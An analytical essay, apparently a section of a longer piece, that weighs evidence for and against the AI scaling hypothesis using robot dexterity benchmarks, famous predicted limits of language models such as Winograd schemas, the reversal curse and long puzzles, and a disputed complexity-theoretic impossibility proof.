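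Few participants on either side have committed themselves this far, but the wording still leaves room for argument. "Pathetic" has no defined threshold, and "beyond 2036" extends past the period Brooks says his predictions cover. He also expects people to keep calling robots humanoid even when they have wheels instead of legs and grippers instead of fingers, so the two sides could disagree about which machines count. His September essay predicts that the first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. That version is easier to check because an auditor could at least establish whether a deployment made money.

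His case combines three limits, with different consequences for the scaling hypothesis.

Video data leaves out touch and force. If dexterity requires them, no training method that uses only video or text will produce it, however much data or compute is added.

Nobody has built a robot hand with jointed fingers that is strong and durable enough for industry, or touch sensing that comes near a human fingertip's. These hardware limits would make even a perfect controller fail, so the resulting failures don't count against any version of the claim.

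The method limit is that most robots learn a policy, which maps current sensor readings to the next action. Brooks suspects that people instead follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go. If he is right, scaling up the present method wouldn't be enough, and someone would have to invent a way for robots to learn both the plan and the adjustments.

A robot that fails to light a match may fail for any of these reasons, and the essay offers no experiment to tell them apart.

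### Fifteen chores announced in advance

Brooks quotes at length from *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, also from September 2025, by Benjie Holson, a colleague at his company. It describes how robots were then learning household tasks. People steered a robot through the same 10 to 30 seconds of activity hundreds of times, and a network learned to imitate them. Holson saw four weaknesses in this method: no force feedback at the wrists, little control of individual fingers, no sense of touch, and a precision of only 1 to 3 centimetres. Folding towels doesn't require overcoming any of these weaknesses, so he published fifteen tasks, most of them chosen because they require overcoming at least one.

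A general-purpose robot could win a medal with one uncut, normal-speed video of it working by itself, if it took no more than ten times as long as Holson had. The table shows the standings when he announced a second round, and what the Chinese company Xingdong Era reported in April 2026.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Round-knob push door: IHMC Robotics | Self-closing push door: unclaimed | Self-closing pull door: Physical Intelligence |
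| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: Physical Intelligence | Turn a sock inside out: Physical Intelligence, then Xingdong Era | Hang a dress shirt: unclaimed |
| Tools | Spray and wipe a window: Physical Intelligence | Make a peanut butter sandwich: Physical Intelligence | Use a key: Physical Intelligence, then Xingdong Era |
| Fingertips | Roll matched socks: completed | Use a dog-waste bag: Physical Intelligence | Peel an orange by hand: Xingdong Era |
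| Wet work | Wipe a counter: Physical Intelligence | Clean peanut butter off its own gripper: Physical Intelligence | Wash a greasy pan: Physical Intelligence |

According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Holson had thought home robots were 15 years away. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics: Part II*, he wrote that robots had completed nearly all the tasks within three months, about 15 months sooner than he expected. Some of the remaining gaps are minor. Nobody had claimed the self-closing push door, though a robot had done the harder pull door. No robot had taken a key dropped into one gripper and used it without the other gripper's help, since Physical Intelligence's robot picked its key up from a table.

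The December results from Physical Intelligence, which are the company's own figures, count against the strongest reading of the data limit. Its robots have simple grippers, and its model works from camera images, a written instruction and the positions of the robot's joints. The model may get some information about force indirectly, because a joint that meets resistance stops short of its target position. Even so, the robots did several tasks without touch sensors that Holson had picked because they would be hard for a robot without touch, at least when allowed ten times as long as a person.

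The robots weren't reliable. Their average success rate was 52%, but they needed only one good video to win a medal. Physical Intelligence also gave a standard vision-language model, trained on pictures and text, the same practice on each task but none of the company's earlier training on other robot tasks. This model never completed a task and got 9% of the way on average, compared with 72% for the company's own model. The earlier robot training was therefore essential. So was practice on the task itself, though most tasks required under nine hours of data. The comparison doesn't measure how much better the robots would get with ten times as much earlier training.

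Peeling an orange is the clearest case of robots overcoming a stated limit. Physical Intelligence's robot could do it only with a tool, which broke Holson's rules. GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) reports Xingdong Era's claims that its robot peeled the orange with its hands, 35% faster, and also beat Physical Intelligence's times for the key and sock tasks.

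The tasks on Holson's second list require more speed and finer control. A robot must catch a thrown egg, hammer in a nail, turn to page 67 of a paperback it is holding, and put a cover on a duvet within 46 minutes. He describes the present state as "the dexterity of a three year old with the patience of a computer". Hammering seems to be a weakness. Nature's *'Robot Olympics' reveal humanoids' rapid progress — and flaws* (2026) reports that humanoids at a separate competition broke sprint records but struggled with nails. After a humanoid beat the human half-marathon record in April, Brooks told Scientific American that seeing a robot do one thing well "fools us into thinking that it has the same general competence as a human". His caution also applies to a video of a robot peeling a single orange.

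### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Figure tested its next model, Helix 2.5, for a limited kind of general competence. Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, announced on 17 September that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent its robots in without any new training. The robots had to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels.

A trial passed only if the robot put away all 13 to 15 toys without a safety intervention by a person, according to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家"考核家务"* from 腾讯科技, Tencent's technology news service. Helix 2.5 succeeded in 237 of 420 blind trials, or 56%, as 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports. An otherwise identical model without the general pretraining succeeded in 9%. Chance could move a result of 56% by about five points either way, and somewhat more because trials in the same home aren't independent, but it can't explain a gap of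 47 points.

Figure designed and graded this trial itself, but the comparison is a good one because both models had the same architecture, settings and task data, and only one had first learned from Index, Figure's collection of recordings of human activity. Figure calls the result "zero-shot" because the homes and the objects in them were new to Helix 2.5, but the model had already practised all three chores elsewhere. None of the chores made up more than 1.9% of Index, but that can still be a lot of practice. Figure says Index grows by about 35 minutes of recordings every second, or some 50,000 hours a day, and 1.9% of one day's recordings is over 900 hours.

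Figure also reported something closer to a scaling experiment. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes four models of the same size, which the company trained on different amounts of Index data, spanning an eightfold range, and then fine-tuned identically. Models trained on more data made smaller errors when predicting the next movement on unseen data. Figure used the runs with less data to predict the error of the run with the most data before training it, and was off by 0.54%.

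That prediction was risky and it succeeded, but it covers a narrow range. If error fell as slowly as GPT-3's loss did with compute, a doubling would lower it by only about 3%, so missing by half a percent is less impressive than it sounds. The curve also measures prediction error, not task success. Figure published success rates only with and without Index, so the published results don't show whether eight times the data makes the robot better at making beds.

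These results weaken Brooks's doubts about learning from recordings of people, since Index did far more for the robot than its task data alone. They hardly test his argument about touch, because toys, bedding and towels tolerate imprecise handling, and Holson had already named towels as the chore that needs no touch. The robot's hands can also sense contact. *Introducing Helix 02*, about the previous model, lists fingertip touch sensors and palm cameras among its inputs and calls them new capabilities of Figure 03, the robot that Helix 2.5 also controls. Figure had moved some way towards Brooks on hardware but disagreed with him about data, and *Introducing Index* declares that "generalization is a data problem".

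Another experiment by Physical Intelligence suggests when recordings of people become useful. Its models at first represented human and robot movements separately. As the company added robot data from other tasks, the two representations came to overlap, and performance in new situations improved along with the overlap. The additions increased both the amount and the variety of data, so, as with SCAN, it is hard to say which was responsible.

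In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, the robotics researcher Kyle Vedder predicts that his field will soon follow language modelling, with large-scale imitation and then reinforcement learning in simulators. He points out that language models could keep growing because almost every new web page contained something that wasn't in their training data. Robots have no ready-made equivalent, and companies are trying to create one. Figure collects recordings through a phone app. Embo (2026), a start-up that announced $110 million of funding in November, plans to pretrain a model on internet video, fine-tune it on experience from its own humanoids, and then have it practise in scenes it generates. Embo accepts that demonstrations can't cover every object a robot will encounter. Its plan doesn't rely on video alone, an approach Brooks had said would fail.

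### Language models at the controls

The best-known language models can also control a robot by using images from its camera and writing code to move it. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tested this in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). It gave each model ten household and industrial tasks and a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model had five practice attempts at each task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. The company then tested it in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

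| Model | Score out of 100 | Full successes in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

The scores are higher than the success counts because a model could earn partial credit. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrives by conveyor. Yet no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine, and only five dishes reached the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts. These results show Moravec's paradox on a small scale. The models did well when the hard part was working out the answer and the movement was a precise push, but they failed at handling cloth, which a small child can put in a washing machine.

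The failure doesn't yet show that the models lack a cognitive skill. Cloth is difficult to simulate, a three-fingered hand is a handicap, and code may be a poor way to control a limp shirt. Having a person operate the same simulated robot through the same controls would show how much of the failure is due to the model. The robot test isn't evidence about scale, because the models differ in training as well as size.

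*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) gives a broader ranking. Its publisher, Playground, evaluates robot-control systems and combines many benchmarks into a Robot Intelligence Index, on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of outscoring a rival. In November GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 took the first two places, ahead of every model designed specifically for robots. The leader's odds of beating π0, Physical Intelligence's October 2024 model, had doubled about every five months for two years, but since September they have doubled about every five weeks.

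Playground suggests that this apparent success for general models reflects companies training them specifically for robots. The models control robots by writing code, so their robot skill should follow their coding skill, and across 21 language models it mostly does. But GPT-6.2 Astra scores 382 points above what its coding results predict, or about nine times the odds, and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 190 points above. Adjusting for general ability as well hardly changes these gaps.

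The comparison between two Google models fits that suspicion. Gemini 4 Carbon reached the 84th percentile in coding, up from the 64th for Gemini 4 Argon, but gained only 70 points on the robot index. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, coding rose by just 7 percentiles and the robot rating by 317 points. Better vision or more training in simulated environments could also produce this pattern. Playground says its public results can't identify the cause, and only the companies know what they trained on.

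Real robots remain much harder. On the most difficult tasks in one real-robot benchmark, the best language model fully finishes one in ten, and each success takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115. Playground projects that a year from now, in November 2027, the top system will finish about nine in ten of these tasks if the pace since September continues, or about a quarter at the older pace. These projections are far enough apart that the results will show which trend was real.

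### A verdict for each claim

A dropped dish, like a failed puzzle, has no bearing on the loss claim. But Figure's four runs mildly support a closely related claim, in which the model predicts movements instead of words and the amount of data grows while the model stays the same size.

If general intelligence includes dexterity, the robot evidence counts against the fixed-recipe claim when the recipe is text prediction. Physical Intelligence's baseline, which had learned from pictures and text, completed no tasks, even after practice on each one. The systems that succeeded had all learned from something more, whether robot experience, recordings of people or reinforcement learning. This is not a refutation, because the baseline was a single model and, as with SCAN and ARC, there was no agreed budget. A proponent could also choose a different recipe from the start, such as predicting movements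 from recordings like Index. Doubters should then ask for Brooks's bag test, because passing it would mean that the recipe had supplied touch or a substitute for it.

The open-recipe claim has gained the most support since September 2025. Robots have done most of the chores that an expert picked because existing methods seemed unlikely to manage them, and general language models now outrank specialised ones. Robots are still far from human-level dexterity, succeeding 56% of the time at tidying, bed-making and towel-folding and about 10% of the time on the hardest real-robot tasks. The "mainly by growing" claim has the least support. In the controlled comparisons, the gains came from pretraining on movement data that companies collected for the purpose, and the language models' sudden lead may come from training aimed at robots. Someone who expects growth to produce human-level dexterity could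 predict a date before 1 January 2036, which would directly contradict Brooks if they both agreed on what counts as "pathetic".

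## Other predicted limits and how they ended

Brooks's forecast about robot hands runs for another nine years. Several older forecasts of what neural networks couldn't do can already be judged, and six are documented well enough to compare with SCAN, ARC and dexterity.

### Pronouns, sums and a pushed table

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the oldest of the six, the Winograd schema test, in 2010 as a replacement for the Turing test. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", the word "it" means the trophy. With "small" in place of "large", "it" means the suitcase. Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern wrote in 2012 that "full access to a large corpus of English text might not help much" with such a test. The tester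 picks one sentence from each pair at random, so any method that ignores the changed word is right only half the time. People get about 95% right.

Training on a large corpus of English text turned out to help a great deal with Winograd schemas. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that the best of six entrants in a 2016 contest scored 58% on similar pronoun problems. On the main set of schemas, one language model reached 72.5% in May 2019 and another reached 90.1% that November. Both had learned from a large body of ordinary text and then practised on pronoun puzzles. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown and colleagues, 2020) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 nearly matched the higher score without that practice, reaching 88% to 90%. There were signs that 45% of the schemas were in GPT-3's training data, but its accuracy on the rest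 was only slightly lower.

Davis and Morgenstern co-wrote the 2022 review, which accepts that machines had beaten the test but concludes that it never adequately measured common sense. Word association alone could solve 37 of the 273 sentences. In one about a storm, for example, "repair" goes with "roof" and "remove" with "tree". The designers had also assumed that because people seem to use common sense to resolve pronouns, a machine would need it too. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in February 2011 that the challenge would attract "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that would not advance understanding.

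The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning. In an appendix to their paper, *Climbing towards NLU*, they asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". It failed, and they wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text. OpenAI had announced GPT-3 a few weeks before their paper appeared at a conference that July. Given worked examples, GPT-3 got essentially every two-digit addition right, though only about one five-digit addition in ten. A smaller version with 13 billion parameters, trained in the same way, got about half the two-digit additions right. This comparison clearly shows that size alone can matter. Correct sums can't refute Bender and Koller's main point, though, because a correct sum doesn't prove the model knows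 what "three" means.

In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Yann LeCun gave the example of an object on a table, which moves when you push the table. He believed that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Within about a year, people had asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 what happens to the object, and both answered correctly. They probably didn't learn the answer from the interview, because most of their training text dates from before October 2021. Both models were larger than their predecessors and had also learned to follow instructions, and nobody separated the two effects. One question is a poor test of LeCun's broader claim that text leaves out much of what people know about objects. The language models that couldn't load a simulated washing machine are better evidence for that claim.

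### Facts that models learn in one direction

The "reversal curse" has lasted longer. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues claimed that a model trained on "A is B" "will not automatically generalize to the reverse direction". They invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time", and fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 phrasings of each fact. For some facts, every phrasing put the name first, and for others, every phrasing put the description first.

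The largest GPT-3 model could name the person from the description 96.7% of the time when the descriptions had come first in training, but 0% of the time when the names had come first. In the name-first case, GPT-3 models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, a 500-fold range, gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. With real people, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. This result is less certain because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on. GPT-4 easily reversed facts given in its prompt, so the failure concerns how models store what they learn in training.

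More training text doesn't obviously help. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the reversal curse persists after trillions of tokens. Most names are rare, so a given fact may appear in only one order however large the training set is. Changing the training objective helps considerably. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% on a reversal task for GLM, which has a different training objective, and 0% for Llama, an ordinary next-token predictor.

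In April, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry confirmed in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) that a newer model with 4 billion parameters still scores near zero after ordinary next-token training. They then placed a copy of each sentence, with some words blanked out, before the full sentence, so that the model had to fill the gaps. Accuracy rose to 45.0% on invented celebrities and 16.7% on comparisons between nonsense words. When they never blanked out the first name, accuracy went back to zero. Inside the network, a fact and its reverse looked like two separate entries, so the model seems to have learned each fact twice without learning that "is" works in both directions.

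Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, kept the training objective and changed the data. They added sentences with no apparent content, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", and a model with 1 billion parameters went from getting almost no reversals right to getting 50% right. Their other example, "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", mentions the reverse relation, so it comes close to practice at the task.

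### Long puzzles

In June 2025 a group at Apple published a claim that newspapers took up within days. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, reported that reasoning models "face a complete accuracy collapse beyond certain complexities". They used four puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least

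2^n − 1 moves

so 8 disks need 255 moves and 10 need 1,023. Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 did well with a few disks and failed almost every time from about 8. Near that point they also began to think less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Supplying the solution method in the prompt made no difference.

Lawsen (2025) replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, most of which Claude Opus wrote. The decisive objection concerned the River Crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people cross in a boat. With three seats, no solution exists for six or more pairs, so Apple had marked the models wrong for failing to solve impossible puzzles. Lawsen also blamed limits on answer length. But by his own estimate of 10 tokens a move, a 64,000-token answer has room for the 12-disk Tower of Hanoi, so the limit can't directly explain a collapse at 8 disks. He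 thought the models were ending their answers before they ran out of room. When he asked for a program that prints the 15-disk solution, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he admits he ran few trials.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested both explanations on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model succeeded on solvable versions of River Crossing with up to 100 pairs. It still failed at Tower of Hanoi from about 8 disks, even when asked for only a few moves at a time. So Apple's River Crossing result was an error, but its Hanoi result partly reflected a real limit.

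Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, got past Hanoi without a better model. Their software gives every move to a fresh copy of a small model and asks repeatedly until one answer leads the others by k votes. If the model is right with probability p, and there is only one rival answer, the vote picks the right move with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

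A model that gets each Tower of Hanoi move right 99% of the time would be expected to fail after about 100 moves on its own. If it is sampled repeatedly for each move until one answer leads by four votes, and its errors are independent, it has about a 99% chance of making all 1,048,575 moves needed for 20 disks. The real system made all of them correctly.

The formula also shows that if p is below one half, more votes make the wrong answer more certain. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found such moves in another of Apple's puzzles, Checkers Jumping, both for o4-mini and for GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort. Having the model look several moves ahead at the difficult points solved many of them. Their tests excluded tools. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers GPT-5 Pro among other models, still describes a sharp collapse on Hanoi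 once the solution becomes too long for a model to keep track of.

How much this matters depends on how well people do on the same task, and the Apple study didn't test any people. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* treats the result as very bad news for the models. But it concedes that many people also go wrong with 8 disks, and adds "that's why we invented computers". If so, a model that writes a correct program has done what a sensible person would do.

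### Going beyond the training data

The broadest of these claims is that a model trained on existing text can only rearrange it. *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, a collection of sceptical arguments from the GPT-3 period, gives a careful version of this claim. It argues that language models learn to write text that would be "maximally unsurprising if found on the internet", which differs from original research, and that people have often wrongly assumed that a system able to do one thing must be able to do another. The blogger nost (2021) predicted in *larger language models may disappoint you*, drafted in July 2021, that larger models "won't be 'smart' in any way that GPT-3 is not". When he published the draft that November, he no longer fully endorsed everything in it.

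In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof and a version in the proof-checking language Lean with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. Mathematicians had previously proved it only up to three dimensions.

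Nobody had proved these results before, so the proofs can't have been in the training data. The models may well have combined known techniques, but most human mathematicians do that too. Anyone who still defends the claim would have to specify how far from the training data a result must be, and apply the same standard to people. Nost's prediction is easier to defend because he was writing about larger text predictors, whereas the systems of 2026 also had reinforcement learning and long reasoning. Nobody has shown what a text predictor of the same size would have proved without them.

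### What the nine cases have in common

The last column lists what seems to have made the difference. Where several things changed at once, the choice is a matter of judgement. "Tools" includes software that splits a task into parts.

| Predicted limit | Claim made | State in December 2026 | Cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | 2010 | Passed in 2019 | Larger models, targeted data, flaw in the test |
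| Combining known words (SCAN) | 2017 | Passed in 2022 | Larger models, targeted data |
| ARC puzzles | 2019 | All three versions passed, 2024 to 2026 | New training, inference compute, targeted data |
| Sums in words | 2020 | Passed in 2020 | Larger models |
| Nothing beyond the training data | 2021 to 2023 | Refuted in 2026 | New training, inference compute |
| Object on a pushed table | 2022 | Passed by 2023 | Larger models, new training |
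| Reversal curse | 2023 | Stands for ordinary next-token training, as far as anyone has tested | New training and targeted data reduce it |
| Long puzzles | 2025 | River Crossing was partly void; Hanoi falls to programs and voting | Flaw in the test, tools |
| Robot dexterity | 2025 | Most of the announced chores done, unreliably | New training, targeted data |

A believer in scaling can point out that six of the nine predicted limits have been overcome and the other three have been partly overcome. Nearly all of this progress came from general learning methods. In the 2016 Winograd contest, most entrants relied on hand-coded knowledge and did no better than chance on new examples. Gwern complained in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that AI researchers "do not learn from any falsified predictions". Someone who has seen six limits overcome should expect the next one to be overcome too, unless there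 is a specific reason why it won't be.

A doubter can point to the last column, where larger models appear in four rows but are the only cause in one, which is about adding small numbers. New training and targeted data appear in five rows each. In the reversal experiments, researchers varied model size 500-fold, and the larger models did no better. *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* adds that a method can solve part of a problem and never solve the rest. Decision trees can correctly label 45% of the pictures in a standard set, but nobody can get them to 99%. The doubter concludes that people removed these limits one at a time, by working out what was missing.

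The doubter has the better case on the fixed-recipe claim, since only the sums clearly support it and the reversal curse counts against it. The believer is right that the open-recipe claim has a good record, but the table doesn't show that growth was the main reason. None of the nine cases bears on the loss claim.

### Why six out of nine is not a success rate

All nine limits are famous, and people work hard to remove famous limits. Researchers collected about 44,000 sentences in the style of Winograd schemas. Apple's paper drew a rebuttal within days, a replication within weeks and a purpose-built system within months. Nobody tries to remove a limit that hasn't been named, or records whether it's still there.

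Selection also makes the limits look more solid at the start than they were. A critic who tries twenty questions and publishes the one that failed has partly selected an unlucky wording. Nost explains that models like GPT-3 continue the text in front of them, so a bad answer may mean that the wording didn't make clear what the questioner wanted. Rewording the question would remove some of these failures without any improvement in the model.

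A fairer count would score every item on a complete list written before the results were known. *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* mentions that GPT-3 couldn't find its way through a small maze described in words or spell long words backwards, and neither task became a well-known benchmark. A few dozen obscure predictions like these would be better evidence about the next limit than nine famous ones.

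### Tests that fall to targeted data

A model that passes a test after practising on thousands of similar items may have failed earlier only because it lacked practice. In 2020 Gwern guessed from GPT-3's curves that models would solve WinoGrande, the set of 44,000 sentences, by the time they had 10 trillion parameters. The following year, a model with 11 billion came close to human accuracy on it after targeted training. That training made up for a roughly 900-fold difference in size, so the score no longer showed what scale alone could do.

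Nost would object that practice can reveal an ability as well as create one. He notes that GPT-3, with a few examples in its prompt, did about as well on many language tasks as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that had been trained on the tasks. BERT can learn a task from as few as 10 to 100 examples, which are surely too few to teach it English, so they mostly show it what the task is. The amount of practice therefore matters, and so does whether the ability carries over to other tasks. Kocijan and colleagues warn that a model trained on pronoun puzzles may apply the fact that small things fit into large ones only when solving such puzzles. SCAN and Winograd could still have served as tests of scale if researchers had given small and large models the same few examples and then tested the same knowledge in another form.

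The reversal curse comes closest to such a test, because the facts are invented and the tester controls every sentence that contains them. The published experiments stop at GPT-3 in one direction and at models with a few billion parameters in the other, and none of them includes people. Repeating Berglund's experiment on the largest current base models would take few resources, since each set has only 30 facts. The researchers should also teach the same facts to human volunteers in one order only and ask for them in the other. If people also lose a good part of their accuracy, a model's score of zero should not be shocking in itself, and researchers should track how the gap between people and models changes as the models grow.

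## Deciding in advance which results count against the claim

Suppose a base model a hundred times larger than today's learns that A is B but still can't infer that B is A. Some people would say that scaling had broken down. In late 2024, after press reports that the newest base models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were disappointing, the researcher Leon Lang listed six things people might mean by saying that scaling has broken down. These could count against different versions of the claim.

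| What "scaling breaks down" might mean | Version it would hurt |
|---|---|
| Loss, minus its floor, no longer follows a straight line on logarithmic axes | Loss claim |
| Loss stays on the line, but skill at real tasks stops improving | Fixed-recipe claim |
| Skill improves, but too slowly to justify the cost | Fixed-recipe claim, if the budget runs out first |
| One of the above, even with machine-written or better data | Fixed-recipe claim for the new data, and to some extent the open-recipe claim |
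| Pretrained models, reasoning models and agents all stop benefiting from scale | Open-recipe claim |
| Nothing that can grow in the next two or three years will justify computing clusters costing about $100 billion | None directly |

The last outcome on the list would not falsify the scaling hypothesis, although one reader thought it would. Investors may decline to fund the training run for reasons unrelated to AI, and without the run, the hypothesis hasn't been tested.

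Participants in the discussion also made the fair demand that people who announce that scaling works be equally precise. In *Will scaling work?*, Patel (2023) wrote a debate between an invented believer and sceptic in which the meaning of "scaling works" shifts in this way. The believer points out that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance from models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of the compute. The sceptic replies that nobody cares about next-token prediction for its own sake. The believer has defended the claim about loss, but the sceptic was asking about skill. Speaking for himself, Patel complains that people could explain GPT-4's abilities as an enormous lookup table, but that no sceptic had put this explanation on record beforehand.

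### How much each kind of failure weighs

A failure counts most against a claim when it would have been unlikely if the claim were true, so the strongest experimental evidence against the fixed-recipe claim is a stable plateau below human level. In such a plateau, skill stops rising while compute grows and the recipe stays the same, and noise or faulty test items can't explain the result. The parties should agree beforehand how long a plateau must last, say over a hundredfold increase in compute, and compare only models from one family.

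Patel's sceptic took Google's Gemini Ultra as a sign of a plateau, because it scored about the same as GPT-4 despite using, by one estimate, almost five times the compute. The believer answered that Google's methods hadn't caught up yet. Comparing two models from different companies can't settle whether scaling has plateaued. The reversal-curse experiments are better evidence because they compared GPT-3 models that differed mainly in size.

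Skill may also keep improving, but so slowly that the budget runs out. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* notes that the steady lines in the 2020 scaling charts have very small exponents, so added compute brings poor returns. With GPT-3's exponent and no floor on the loss, halving the loss takes about 1.9 million times as much compute. Patel's believer estimated that society could buy 10,000 times GPT-4's compute before spending 1% of world output on it. By the same formula, that increase would lower the loss by 36%. If some skill needs a larger drop, the fixed-recipe claim is false at that budget.

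The sceptic estimated that a system able to write a scientific paper would need 10^35 operations. Nobody has come near that figure, yet OpenAI's models were proving open conjectures by 2026. The sceptic extrapolated from scaling curves for text prediction, so the estimate may still be right about the fixed recipe. Exhausting the compute budget on one recipe is only weak evidence against the open-recipe claim, because its supporters can keep looking for a recipe that needs less compute until the deadline.

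If some skills depend on data that nobody can collect, the fixed-recipe claim is false at every budget, but this is hard to establish. Rodney Brooks's objection about touch, for example, holds only until somebody records touch well enough. Patel's sceptic calculated that 10^35 operations would require 100,000 times more text than seemed to exist. The believer replied that if a bigger internet would have produced a human-level mind, the method works and only the data is lacking. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but not of a claim with a date, because anyone who promises a result by 2029 also promises that the data will exist by then.

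A skill may also appear only after someone introduces a new method. This counts against the claim only if the old method would have failed even when scaled up. The success of o3 on the ARC puzzles, for example, doesn't prove that an enlarged GPT-4 would have failed. To refute the fixed-recipe claim, someone would have to scale the old recipe to the agreed budget and find that it still fails.

The new method would count against the open-recipe claim only if it fell outside "the present line of work", so the parties need a list of what that line includes. A model that permanently changes its own parameters as it works might fall outside it. Patel gave a 70% chance that "scaling + algorithmic progress + hardware advances" would produce general AI by 2040, a hypothesis so broad that almost any invention could fit it.

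### Proofs of impossibility

A valid proof that learning can't produce general intelligence would outweigh any experiment, because it would hold for every practical budget. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues believe they have one (*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, 2024).

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples. Each example pairs a situation with something a person did in it. Ingenia's examples contain no errors or bias, she may use any learning method, present or future, and she knows that a suitable program exists. The standard is also very low. Her program A only has to satisfy

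Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours a person might show in s. The fraction is therefore the success rate of random guessing. The margin ε(n) may shrink as the length n of the situation's description grows, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. Ingenia may even fail most of the time.

The proof shows that an efficient way of doing this would also solve a problem that is known to be hard:

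1. A source produces strings of bits, each with a label of 0 or 1. Either some small, fast program predicts every label, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to say which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable, given standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP (that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve).
2. Suppose Ingenia has an efficient learning method. Apply it to this source, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviour.
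3. Test the resulting programs on fresh examples. If one beats chance, a perfect program exists. If repeated attempts all fail, there almost certainly isn't one.
4. Ingenia's method would thus solve an intractable problem efficiently, so no such method can exist.

Van Rooij's group concludes that the resources needed grow astronomically as situations approach real-life complexity, and that any AI system built soon will be a "decoy". If the proof applied to the real task, it would refute the open-recipe claim too.

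Guerzhoy (2024) explains in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the problem is in the second step. Ingenia needed a method that learns from human behaviour, but the proof requires one that learns from any source a computer can sample quickly. Human behaviour is highly structured; people's chess moves, for example, obey the rules of chess. A method could exploit such structure and still be useless on arbitrary bits. The same four steps would "prove" that no network can learn to label photographs, or even to tell dark pictures from bright ones. The theorem shows only that no efficient method learns from every source, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

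Van Rooij's group argues that idealised conditions make Ingenia's job easier than a real engineer's, so the real job must be at least as hard. Guerzhoy answers that Ingenia's job may be much harder, because it requires coping with any source of data. The idealised conditions therefore don't establish that the real job is at least as hard.

Pointing to human behaviour that nobody can learn to predict, such as enciphering messages with a secret key, wouldn't repair the proof. A person without the key couldn't predict the output either, so an AI's failure to predict it wouldn't reveal a missing skill. Guerzhoy's objection defeats the published proof but leaves the question open, and he acknowledges that he has not proved that human-like AI is learnable. The journal that published the proof also published his objections in 2026.

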